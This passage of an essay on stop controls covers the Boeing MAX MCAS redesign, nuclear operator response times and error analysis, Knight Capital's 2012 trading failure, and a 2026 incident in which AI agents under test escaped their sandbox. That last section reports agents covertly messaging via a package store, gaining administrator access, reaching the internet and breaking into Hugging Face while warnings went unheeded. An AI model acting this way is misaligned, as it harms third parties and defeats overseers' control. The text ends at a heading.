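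Flight 302 is harder to reconcile with Boeing's reasoning. The directive had been in force for four months, and the pilots did use the cutout. The directive noted that pilots could reduce the column force with electric trim beforehand, but did not require this, as it should have for an airplane already far out of trim. The pilots departed from the directive when they apparently restored power, but by then following it meant relying on a wheel they had been unable to turn.

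The existing procedure could therefore stop the motor, but it was a weak defence against the whole failure. The pilots had to choose it from several checklists and use it while the airplane was still close to trim.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for about 20 months, as Flightradar24 notes. The FAA cleared a modified version to fly in November 2020, and European regulators followed in January 2021. The main changes were:

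| Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|
| One sensor could activate MCAS | The computers compare both sensors and disable MCAS if they disagree by more than a set amount |
| MCAS could act repeatedly while the reading stayed high | It can act only once for each high-angle event |
| Each input had a limit, but the total did not | Pilots can always overcome MCAS by pulling on the column |
| The sensor-disagreement alert worked only with an optional display | The alert works on every MAX |
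| Pilots relied on the existing runaway-stabilizer checklist | Pilots have revised checklists and train for the failure in a simulator |

With the flaps up, the new software disables MCAS when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more. They differed by about 20 degrees on the two Lion Air flights and by 59 degrees on Flight 302, so the software would have kept MCAS off on all three. This is a much stronger safeguard than a faster cutout because it works without the pilots having to diagnose anything.

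Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is right, so when they disagree, the airplane has to do without MCAS for the rest of that flight. This tradeoff is sensible because pilots rarely need MCAS and an unwanted input can be deadly. Auto GCAS on the F-16 likewise does nothing when its data are unsound. The comparison also cannot detect a fault if both sensors fail in the same way. The other two limits still help in that case, because MCAS would act only once and the pilots could hold the nose up against it.

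The pilots still have to deal with the shaking column and the conflicting airspeeds. In the 2018 simulator exercise, crews that had a bad sensor but kept the flaps extended, which prevented MCAS from acting, completed their checklists and had no significant trouble returning to land. This suggests the remaining work is manageable, at least for crews who expect it.

European regulators wanted more, including a third source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. In December 2022, Congress required Boeing to offer both, and required airlines to retrofit their existing MAXs within three years of the FAA certifying the larger MAX 10. The FAA had not certified the MAX 10 by the end of 2025, so the three years had not begun. The redesigned MCAS was in service by then, but many crews would still have had to fly with the column shaking if they got a false stall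 warning.

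## Time allowances for operators in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear engineers assume that operators need many minutes to respond to a fault, whereas Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted movement of the stabilizer within about four seconds. One American nuclear standard adds a minute for every control the operators have to move. If a plant's design leaves less time than operators are assumed to need, the engineers cannot count on them to act in time and have to automate the action, cut the number of steps or find more time.

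Most of the manual steps are for cooling the fuel. Stopping the nuclear reaction takes seconds, but the fuel still gives off about 7% of its full-power heat just after shutdown and about 1% a few hours later. The crew therefore has to keep water flowing over the fuel, which can mean operating a long series of valves and pumps.

### One action to stop the reactor

Control rods stop the reaction by absorbing neutrons. In most pressurized-water reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, and cutting the current lets them fall. The rods are fully inserted within a few seconds, whether sensors or operators trigger the shutdown, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*. Several sensors monitor each important condition, so one broken sensor does not shut down a plant that is working normally. U.S. rules require the protection system to act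 automatically before a foreseeable fault damages the fuel, according to review guidance from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2013).

Manual shutdown can be as simple as automatic shutdown because stopping the reaction is right in almost every emergency, so an operator does not need to know which pipe has broken. A confirmation step would add delay and prevent little harm, since an unnecessary shutdown only loses the owner some electricity, whereas a mistaken missile launch can kill people.

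The AEC (1973), the NRC's predecessor, rejected some designers' argument that a row of switches, one for each component, was enough for starting a safety system by hand. Individual switches would not start the supporting equipment or put the actions in the right order. The AEC's guide called for a control that does everything the automatic signal does and carries the sequence through to the end, which made batching an official expectation for nuclear plants. A draft revision, NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), added that designers should minimize the number of separate manipulations. It also kept the individual controls so that a crew could start a pump that had failed to respond to the main command.

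### A minute for each manipulation

Cooling a damaged plant usually takes more than one command. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), helps designers decide which of these actions they can leave to people. It sets minimum times for accidents that shut the reactor down automatically. If the plant gives operators at least the minimum time, its safety analysis may *credit* the action, meaning it may assume the operators will perform it. The times are design margins and do not describe how fast crews work.

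*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the values from that edition. These depend on how often engineers expect the event to occur. In them, n is the number of separate manipulations the action requires.

| Type of event | Expected frequency per reactor | Time to diagnose | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately frequent | At least once in 10 years | 5 min | 1 + n min |
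| Infrequent | Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 min | 3 + n min |
| Limiting fault | Rarer than once in 100 years | 20 min | 5 + n min |

Suppose a limiting fault requires eight manipulations. The minimum time is 20 + 5 + 8 = 33 minutes. If a water tank lasts 32 minutes and the valves take 2 minutes to move, the operators have only 30 minutes, which allows at most five manipulations, so the design fails the test. The designer could install a larger tank or automate at least three of the manipulations. Combining all eight under one control would lower the minimum to 26 minutes.

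A minute is 40 times the 1.5 seconds per step in the invented emergency procedure earlier. Part of the difference is the time operators need to read steps aloud, find the right control on a long panel and check that a valve has moved, and the rest is margin. Lee and colleagues report that the values are based on simulator measurements and reflect the 95% level of operators' responses, so they are meant to cover slow crews as well as typical ones.

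The classification of an event can matter more than the number of steps. Lee and colleagues consider a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries cooling water out of the reactor's circuit for treatment. With one manipulation, the standard's minimum is 7 minutes if the break is classed as moderately frequent and 14 if it is classed as infrequent. Korean plants class it as moderately frequent but credit no operator action for 30 minutes. The American design on which they are based classes it as infrequent, and the NRC let it credit action after 10 minutes, less than the standard's 14.

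Lee and colleagues, who work for a company that designs Korean plants, argue that 30 minutes is too conservative because it makes the calculated accident worse than it needs to be. They have a commercial interest in a shorter time, and they acknowledge that someone would have to verify the values for Korean plants.

The 1994 edition is no longer current. ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers how plants calculate, validate and track the times for these actions, which is a wider task than setting minimum times for designers to use.

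The standard also limits the consequences of a mistake. Its 1984 edition, as quoted in NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), lets operators perform a safety action only where one wrong manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. Extra time alone cannot give a long procedure this protection. At an error rate of 1% per step, about one in ten crews would make at least one mistake in ten steps, but the rule keeps the plant within its design requirements after any single mistake.

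#### Ten steps and a draining tank

At the Salem plant in New Jersey, the steps for switching the emergency pumps to a second water source were hard to fit into the available time. After a pipe break, these pumps first draw water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs low, the crew has to switch them to the water that has collected at the bottom of the containment building. At Unit 2, some of the valves opened and closed automatically, but the crew still had to perform more than ten manual actions.

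NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-60* (1997) describes what the owner found when it recalculated the times in 1995 and 1996. The analysts assumed faster drainage and included "three-point" communication, in which an operator repeats an order back and the person who gave it confirms it. This confirmation step adds time to every order.

| | Small pipe break | Break in an accumulator line |
|---|---|---|
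| Time allotted for the switchover | 11.8 min | 12.9 min |
| Time until the crew had to stop the pumps | 10 min | 7.9 min |
| Time without pumped cooling | 1.8 min | 5 min |

The owner concluded that the core would stay under water during the gap in pumping and changed the procedure without asking the NRC. The NRC objected that operators now had to stop and restart the pumps under time pressure, which gave them more chances to make mistakes, and that the pumps might not restart so soon after stopping. The change also defeated the purpose of the earlier automation, which was to keep the pumps running throughout.

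The owner then rewrote the procedure to avoid the interruption, and every crew completed it in a simulator well within the time. The 1994 formula would have allowed 15 minutes just to carry out ten manipulations in a limiting fault. Salem's crews were therefore probably much faster than the standard allows for, although the notice does not give their times or the number of steps in the new procedure.

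The owner of the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota also tried to lengthen the time its analysis gave operators to shut off cooling water to less important equipment after an earthquake. It assumed that a canal not designed to withstand an earthquake would keep supplying water for at least an hour after one. The NRC took enforcement action.

### Half an hour without credit

Some regulators want designs that need no help from operators for an initial period, often called the *grace period*. In Britain, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Office for Nuclear Regulation guidance for inspectors, sets this at about 30 minutes.

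ONR acknowledges that the half-hour figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It reasons that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when many alarms sound at once and nobody yet understands the situation. A fixed half hour also forces designers to provide enough water and automatic equipment early on, before anyone can argue that fast operator action would compensate for a small tank.

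The steps still count after the half hour. If the crew needs t<sub>p</sub> minutes to detect, diagnose and plan, and s minutes to carry out the steps, the safety analysis can assume that they finish at

the larger of 30 and t<sub>p</sub>, plus s

For eight one-minute steps and a crew that is ready after 20 minutes, that gives 38 minutes. The 1994 American standard would allow 33 minutes for a limiting fault but only 14 for a moderately frequent event. The British rule does not distinguish between the two, so it favours automation most strongly for common faults that crews know well.

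Regulators also count the time allowance from different points. ONR counts from when the plant alerts the operators, while the association of Western European regulators counts from the initiating event. If an alarm appears five minutes after the event, the crew has five minutes less to respond under the European rule. For work outside the control room, international guidance suggests 60 minutes because someone has to get to the equipment.

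ONR allows exceptions where the grace period makes little sense. A crane driver who sees a load move wrongly is already paying attention, and stopping the crane is always the right response, so analysts can credit a faster reaction. Operators may also act early by starting a safety system before the automatic signal does, or by repairing one that has failed. But they should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it.

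Automation can be much more reliable than people in the first few minutes. In NRC's *Item B-17*, a 1982 analysis, the staff assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. The staff made these assumptions to set priorities and called the uncertainties very large.

Despite the hundredfold difference, the NRC closed the issue in 2000 without imposing new requirements. Its staff had estimated that requiring plants to automate more actions would cost $72 million and prevent about one core meltdown per 2.6 million reactor-years. The NRC cited better operator training, plant-specific simulators and emergency procedures based on symptoms. These procedures let a crew respond to falling pressure before working out the cause, which reduces the time needed to decide but not the time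 needed to carry out the steps.

### Predicting errors with THERP

Nuclear analysts use *human reliability analysis* to estimate how often crews will fail, which a time allowance does not show. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia Laboratories developed one of its first methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), and published the final version in *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983).

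An analyst breaks the task into steps, looks up a basic error probability for each one, adjusts it for stress and then allows for mistakes that someone catches. Diagnosis has its own curve, which depends on time. For one abnormal event, the nominal values are:

| Time available for diagnosis | Chance that the crew fails to diagnose the event |
|---|---|
| 1 min | 100% |
| 10 min | 10% |
| 20 min | 1% |
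| 30 min | 0.1% |
| 60 min | 0.01% |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, the chance of a failed diagnosis after t minutes is 10<sup>−t/10</sup>. Each minute that manual steps take away from diagnosis therefore makes failure about 26% more likely.

For written procedures, Swain and Guttmann put the chance of skipping any given step at 0.1% if the list has no more than ten items and the operators tick them off. For a longer list it is 0.3%. Without ticking, the chance rises to 0.3% for the short list and 1% for the longer one. If the operators have a procedure but do not use it, the chance is 5%.

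Stress increases these error rates. A heavy workload doubles the rate for an experienced operator who is following steps one by one. A sense of danger multiplies it by five, or by ten for a novice.

Suppose a crew has 30 minutes in total and each step takes one minute. The table below compares a 10-step procedure with a 20-step one, assuming that the operators are experienced, tick off the steps and feel in danger.

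| | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Time left for diagnosis | 20 min | 10 min |
| Chance of failing to diagnose | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of skipping any one step | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Chance of skipping at least one | 4.9% | 26% |
| Chance of either failure | 5.8% | 33% |

In this calculation, doubling the number of steps makes failure almost six times as likely. The longer list has more steps to skip, operators skip each one more often, and the crew has less time to diagnose the problem. The calculation assumes that any skipped step causes failure, and it leaves out wrong actions, such as turning the neighbouring valve.

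A colleague who checks the work can help a great deal, provided that he really checks. Suppose he would miss one error in ten on his own. If his check is independent, the chance of an uncorrected omission in the long procedure falls from 26% to 3%. But people who work together tend to share assumptions. For two people who depend strongly on each other, THERP replaces the checker's own failure rate N with

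(1 + N) ÷ 2

which is 55% here. The chance of an uncorrected omission is then about 15%. The captain's adviser on the Vincennes did not check at all, so even 55% may flatter some checkers.

THERP's probabilities look precise but rest on limited evidence. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) describes them as generic probabilities derived by the project. Much of the derivation was expert judgement, because nobody had observed enough real accidents to count how often operators skipped a step. THERP is therefore more useful for comparing two procedures than for stating how often either will fail.

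### Comparing predictions with real crews

The Halden Reactor Project in Norway tested such predictions in its control-room simulator. About a dozen teams of analysts, using different methods, predicted how crews would perform in simulated accidents. Fourteen crews of licensed operators then worked through those accidents. Forester and colleagues set out the lessons in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014).

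In one accident scenario, a tube broke inside a steam generator and let radioactive water leak into the steam system. Fourteen crews had to find and isolate the damaged generator. In the simple version, 13 of them did so within the 20 minutes allowed. In the harder version, a steam pipe also broke and the usual radiation alarms were missing. Seven crews took longer than the 25 minutes allowed.

Time alone would have predicted that result very poorly. If isolating the generator took five of the 25 minutes, THERP's nominal curve would put the chance of a late diagnosis at about 1%, but half the crews were late. A careful THERP analyst would have raised the estimate because of the missing alarms, but the prediction would then have depended mainly on the analyst's judgement of how confusing the situation was.

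A later task showed the effect of one misleading indicator even more clearly. A relief valve failed to close completely, and the crew had to shut a second valve behind it within five minutes. The manual action was the same and took the same few seconds whether or not the indicator was correct. All seven crews succeeded when the indicator correctly showed the relief valve open, but all seven failed when it wrongly showed the valve closed.

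No method performed best throughout. The analysts' estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more, and some teams gave a reasonable probability but misjudged what would make the task difficult. In a follow-up study in an American plant's simulator, several teams of analysts used the same method and still disagreed, so the choice of analyst mattered as well as the choice of method.

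Results from 14 crews can show that a predicted failure rate is badly wrong, such as 1% for a task that half of them fail, but 14 crews are too few to confirm a low rate. Even if none of them fails, the true rate could be as high as 19% at the usual 95% confidence level, so the result is consistent with predictions of both one in 1,000 and one in ten. The crews also knew that something would go wrong during the session.

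#### Procedures on a screen

Researchers at Halden also developed COPMA, an early computer-based procedure system. Converse tested its second version in *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedure Manual II* (1995). Eight teams of two licensed operators ran a scaled-down model of a reactor, and each team handled one simulated accident with paper procedures and another with computerized ones.

During the accidents, the operators made half as many errors with the computer as with paper, but they took longer to start the procedure. In normal operation, Converse found no difference in errors or speed. The computer is therefore better suited to a long procedure with half an hour to spare than to a short one that has to begin at once. Eight teams are a small sample, and these operators had used paper procedures for years but had only just learned the computer system.

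Computer procedures also change how a crew works together. With paper procedures, a supervisor reads out a step, and an operator finds the reading and answers. Roth and O'Hara (2002) studied crews learning to use a modernized control room, where the supervisor could see most of the readings on his own screen. This saved time and freed the other operators to watch the plant, but they no longer heard every step, so crews had to make a deliberate effort to keep one another informed. Operators also have less chance to object if a supervisor silently follows the wrong branch of a procedure.

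### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down within about eight seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape.

A light in the control room went out when the system sent the command to close the valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. About two minutes into the accident, the emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. Less than three minutes later, the operators turned one pump off and cut the flow from the other. They did not close a second valve, behind the stuck one, until two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began. By then the core was badly damaged, and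 about half of it eventually melted.

The operators cut the flow because their gauge showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the top of the circuit, and their training had taught them to fear overfilling it. In most leaks this level falls, but here it rose because the water was escaping from the top of the pressurizer itself. NRC staff later noted that the operators had not learned to recognize this kind of leak and that many helpful instruments were out of sight of their normal working positions.

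This crew overrode the pumps within minutes, so faster controls would not have helped. More time would not have been enough either, because they had over two hours and still misread the leak. ONR's rule against disabling a safety system that the plant still needs is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. The rule must still let operators stop pumps that have started in error, because too much water can also damage a plant.

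Within days of the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC told plants of the same design to keep the emergency pumps running until the cooling water was at least 50°F below its boiling point, unless other pumps had taken over. This meant operators had to compare temperature and pressure before stopping the pumps. During the accident, that comparison would have shown that the water was close to boiling, even though the pressurizer looked full.

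## Halting faulty trading software: Knight Capital in 2012

For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's trading software bought and sold shares that no customer wanted. It had no automatic shutdown for dangerous faults, so it kept trading while the firm's staff looked for the cause. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight, a stockbroker in Jersey City, accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed U.S. shares. The fullest account of that morning is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates U.S. stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order explains the software failure in detail but gives few times for what Knight's staff did, so the timing of the response comes mainly from press reports, some of which cite unnamed sources.

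### Why the software kept ordering

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 100 shares each. It had to keep count so that it would stop at 1,000. The count failed because of several changes over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
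2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.
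4. From 27 July a technician copied the new code to SMARS's eight servers but missed one. Knight did not require a second person to check.

The program began on 1 August. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the same flag started Power Peg. That server kept sending orders to the exchanges long after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to SMARS.

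The technician copied the code to eight servers by hand and could have missed any one of them. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event.

### What the staff could see

From 8:01 a.m., about an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's computers sent a group of employees 97 automatic e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Someone who did read one could have concluded from the wording that an old function was safely off.

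When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. Their monitoring tool had no alarms, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each position had come from.

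The NYSE also noticed the problem and contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell, according to *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012). A press account quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) puts the first call at about 9:35.

| Time | Event | NYSE trading volume against the previous week's average |
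|---|---|---|
| 8:01 | First automatic e-mail | – |
| 9:30 | Market opens and unwanted orders begin | 12% higher in the first minute |
| By the third minute | Orders continue | 116% higher |
| About 9:35 | NYSE staff call Knight | Not given |
| 9:58 | Orders continue | Peak, at about six times the average |
| About 10:15 | Unwanted orders have ended | Close to the average |

Knight therefore detected the problem early in the 45 minutes. Most of the delay came afterwards.

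### Diagnosis before containment

Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to find and repair the fault while SMARS was still trading. According to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*, the team looked through eight sets of software before they understood what had happened.

One attempt by Knight's staff to fix the problem made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a reasonable thing to try, because the code had gone live that morning and removing a recent change often restores a system to its last working state. But incoming orders still carried the flag, which started Power Peg on servers without the new code, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

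It is unclear how much removing the code added to the loss, because the SEC does not say when the team removed it or how many orders the seven servers then mishandled. The SEC counts 212 customer orders that went through Power Peg and says they arrived before the market opened, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that later orders also triggered the fault.

To disconnect the SMARS router from the market, the team would only have had to suspect the router, without knowing which server was at fault or why. To halt only the faulty server, they would have had to find it first. In general, a narrower stop requires more diagnosis, a tradeoff that also affects stop controls for AI agents. Knight's staff may have hesitated because they could not trace the positions to SMARS, although the unread e-mails mentioned it.

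Stopping all of SMARS would have done little harm by comparison. It handled roughly 1% of trading in listed U.S. shares, and its customers could have waited or used another broker. Knight eventually told clients to send their orders elsewhere anyway, Daily Maverick reported. Stopping first would have delayed the diagnosis by perhaps a minute. Knight tried to diagnose the fault first, so SMARS kept trading for most of the 45 minutes.

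The delay astonished traders at other firms. David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two would have surprised him. The SEC's finding is narrower than their headline, which was that Knight had no "off" switch. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff may have been able to cut the connection but not known that they were allowed to.

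It is unclear who ended the trading. The SEC writes that Knight stopped sending orders, while the account Slashdot quotes says the NYSE called several times before deciding to shut the firm off. Both may be true, since SMARS sent orders to more than one trading venue.

### Ten million dollars a minute

Knight's first estimate of its loss was $440 million. Its results for the third quarter put the trading loss at $457.6 million, and WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* gives a total cost of $461.1 million. Using the SEC's figures, the average is

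$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

The loss built up unevenly, so stopping ten minutes earlier might not have saved the $102 million that the average rate implies. Trading was much heavier at 9:58 than in the first minute, and Knight's own orders were moving prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that Knight buys a stock at a constant rate, that every share it buys raises the price by the same small amount, and that the price later returns to where it began. After t minutes, the number of shares Knight holds is proportional to t, and so is the average amount it has overpaid for each share. The loss is therefore proportional to t<sup>2</sup>. A stop after 10 minutes would leave a loss of

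$460 million × (10 ÷ 45)<sup>2</sup> ≈ $23 million

Applying the average loss per minute to the same stop gives $102 million. The model is crude, but it is probably right that the first minutes cost less than the average and the later ones cost more.

Part of the loss arose after the orders stopped. Knight was left with shares worth about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in another 74. It had to close these positions, and according to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount. The final loss depended on the prices Knight could get for a very large portfolio when every buyer knew it was in trouble, and a smaller portfolio would have been easier to sell.

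### Controls that could not stop an order

Knight had several risk controls, but none of them could stop these orders:

| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Error checks on customers' orders | They came before SMARS, so they did not cover the orders it sent out |
| Price limit of 9.5% from the market price | It did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened |
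| $2 million position limit on the account | Knight had not linked it to anything that blocked orders |
| Position monitor | It relied on a person to notice the problem and act |
| Automatic shutdown after losses | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

The $2 million limit was potentially the most useful. Knight's purchases and short sales reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million per second. If the limit had blocked further orders automatically, SMARS would have reached it in less than a second at that rate, and in about 80 seconds at a hundredth of that rate. However, the account also held positions from other sources, so a limit that low might have interrupted normal trading on other days.

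The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it as a more precise control. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and SMARS had already bought 1,000, a further purchase of any size would be wrong. This check needs no dollar threshold or judgement about whether the market is unusually busy.

Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system, partly by making it stop quoting prices after a trade, but did not ask whether its other systems needed a similar stop. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control such risks.

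### Kill switches on the exchanges

In trading, a *kill switch* is a control that cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. Some brokers had their own before 2012. Howard Tai, an industry analyst, said every firm he had worked for had an automatic one. After Knight's loss, the exchanges began adding switches that would work even when a broker failed to stop its own trading.

At an SEC meeting in October 2012, the panelists all supported a kill switch but disagreed about how to implement it. SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology* reports that they worried about a switch being triggered at the wrong time and wanted time for explanation first. That would reduce mistaken stops. However, the NYSE had already tried telephoning Knight, and at Knight's average pace a two-minute conversation would have added almost $300 million of unwanted positions.

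A Nasdaq proposal published by the SEC (2014) replaces the conversation with a limit set in advance. Each firm can choose a limit on the total value of its trades for the day. Nasdaq e-mails the firm at 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95% of the limit. If the firm exceeds it, the system cancels the firm's open orders and blocks new ones without waiting for a person. The firm must then explain what happened and why it is safe to resume.

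The e-mails would not have helped much in a case like Knight's, because with a limit of $100 million and Knight's average pace, only about 20 seconds would have passed between the first e-mail and the stop. Nasdaq's limit applies to "net" exposure, but Nasdaq does not explain how purchases and sales offset each other. If a purchase of one stock cancels a sale of another, Knight's $6.65 billion of positions would have counted as only $350 million. The switch is optional, and a firm that had not linked its own limits to its orders might not have used Nasdaq's either.

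Other switches leave the decision to a person. Nasdaq (2015) proposed one for its options market that lets a firm withdraw its quotes and cancel its orders by sending a message, so one action replaces many separate cancellations. FinanceFeeds' *Nasdaq ISE plans to expand Kill Switch risk protection* describes a version on a separate screen that works even if the firm's own systems have failed.

#### What a stop can cost

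Cancelling every order can create new risks. A firm that has just sold 50,000 shares it does not own may have an open order to buy them back, to protect itself against a price rise. If the kill switch cancels that order and the price rises by $1, the firm loses $50,000 on a sound trade.

A kill switch also leaves existing positions open. If one had stopped Knight's trading after ten minutes, the firm would have been far better off, but it would still have had to sell whatever it had accumulated. It would have been exposed to price changes until it did, and a block on new orders could have delayed the sale.

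Mistaken stops are most likely on days when legitimate trading is unusually heavy. On Nasdaq, trading desks that share one identifier also share one limit, so a fault at one desk stops them all. Firms can reduce this risk by using separate identifiers or a higher limit, but a higher limit also lets a real fault run longer. Nasdaq made one exception to protect its opening and closing auctions. The switch leaves auction orders in place just before each auction, when the exchange's rules forbid cancellations, so an erroneous order could still trade in the auction.

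These costs follow from the design. Nasdaq's 2014 proposal gives no estimate of how often they would occur.

#### Evidence since 2014

There is little public evidence of how well the switches have worked. In 2021 an options exchange proposed to retire a switch that removed the quotes of market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. In its filing, available through govinfo, the exchange cited a lack of demand and said that the firms it consulted raised no objections. Justia (2021) hosts a similar filing. The lack of demand suggests market makers did not value that tool, perhaps because they had other ways to withdraw their quotes. It is weak evidence about switches that trigger automatically, and a stop control can be worth keeping even if nobody uses it for years.

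Nasdaq probably has better evidence, because firms must explain what triggered a kill switch before they can trade again. A published count of those explanations would show how many stops were mistaken, but not how much money the other stops saved.

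## Detecting and stopping AI agents: the incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet. It began stopping the tests on 19 July but didn't realize until the next day that its own agents were behind the attack, which Hugging Face had already disclosed.

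Knight's staff noticed their faulty software within minutes and then spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. At OpenAI, more than eight days passed between the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data and the alert that led staff to stop the tests. They took another five and a half hours to begin. They had also received warnings early enough to prevent the attack.

### The test and the attack

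The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI runs such tests in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the most a model can do. The agents could still fetch software from Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's network. They used the store to leave messages for one another and eventually to reach the internet.

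In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an experimental model it had trained to be persistent. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

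For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of the independent research organization and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. Nobody could have read them all at that rate, more than nine a minute, but a short sample would have shown that supposedly isolated agents were communicating.

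METR did not examine how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident, so the response times below come from OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the start of the agreed period, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed came from 7 July or later.

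| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first message in the package store | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the store | – |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal network | Investigated an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
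| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store | Found the compromise and took the store offline |
| 7 July | – | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | – |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained the first internal data from Hugging Face | – |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Were breaking into OpenAI's own systems | Received a new alert |
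| 19 July, 17:37 | – | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | – | Connected the tests to the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

### Warnings before the attack

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the behavior behind the attack to May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. These two failures need different remedies. The 27 June alert was one the company failed to act on.

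OpenAI's responders handled the first part of that alert well, tracing the network scan to an ExploitGym test and seeing that agents were using the package store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test, and Hugging Face lost its first data 14 days later.

OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons or say whether they had the authority to stop a test themselves. They may have expected strange behavior from agents taking a hacking test, much as the Stark's tactical action officer expected another Iraqi jet to fly past. But OpenAI could have repeated an interrupted test later, so a mistaken stop would have done little harm, and the staff did not need to be certain of danger to justify one.

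The agents' activity overloaded the store late on 4 July, giving the responders a second chance. This time they found that agents had administrator access. They took the store offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported the main flaw to the store's developer. The tests were running again by 7 July.

The responders had repaired the store, but the models and their tasks had not changed. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know on 5 and 6 July that the message board existed or understand how much it mattered. Responders had identified it eight days earlier, but the information had not reached those leaders.

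### From the alert to the stop

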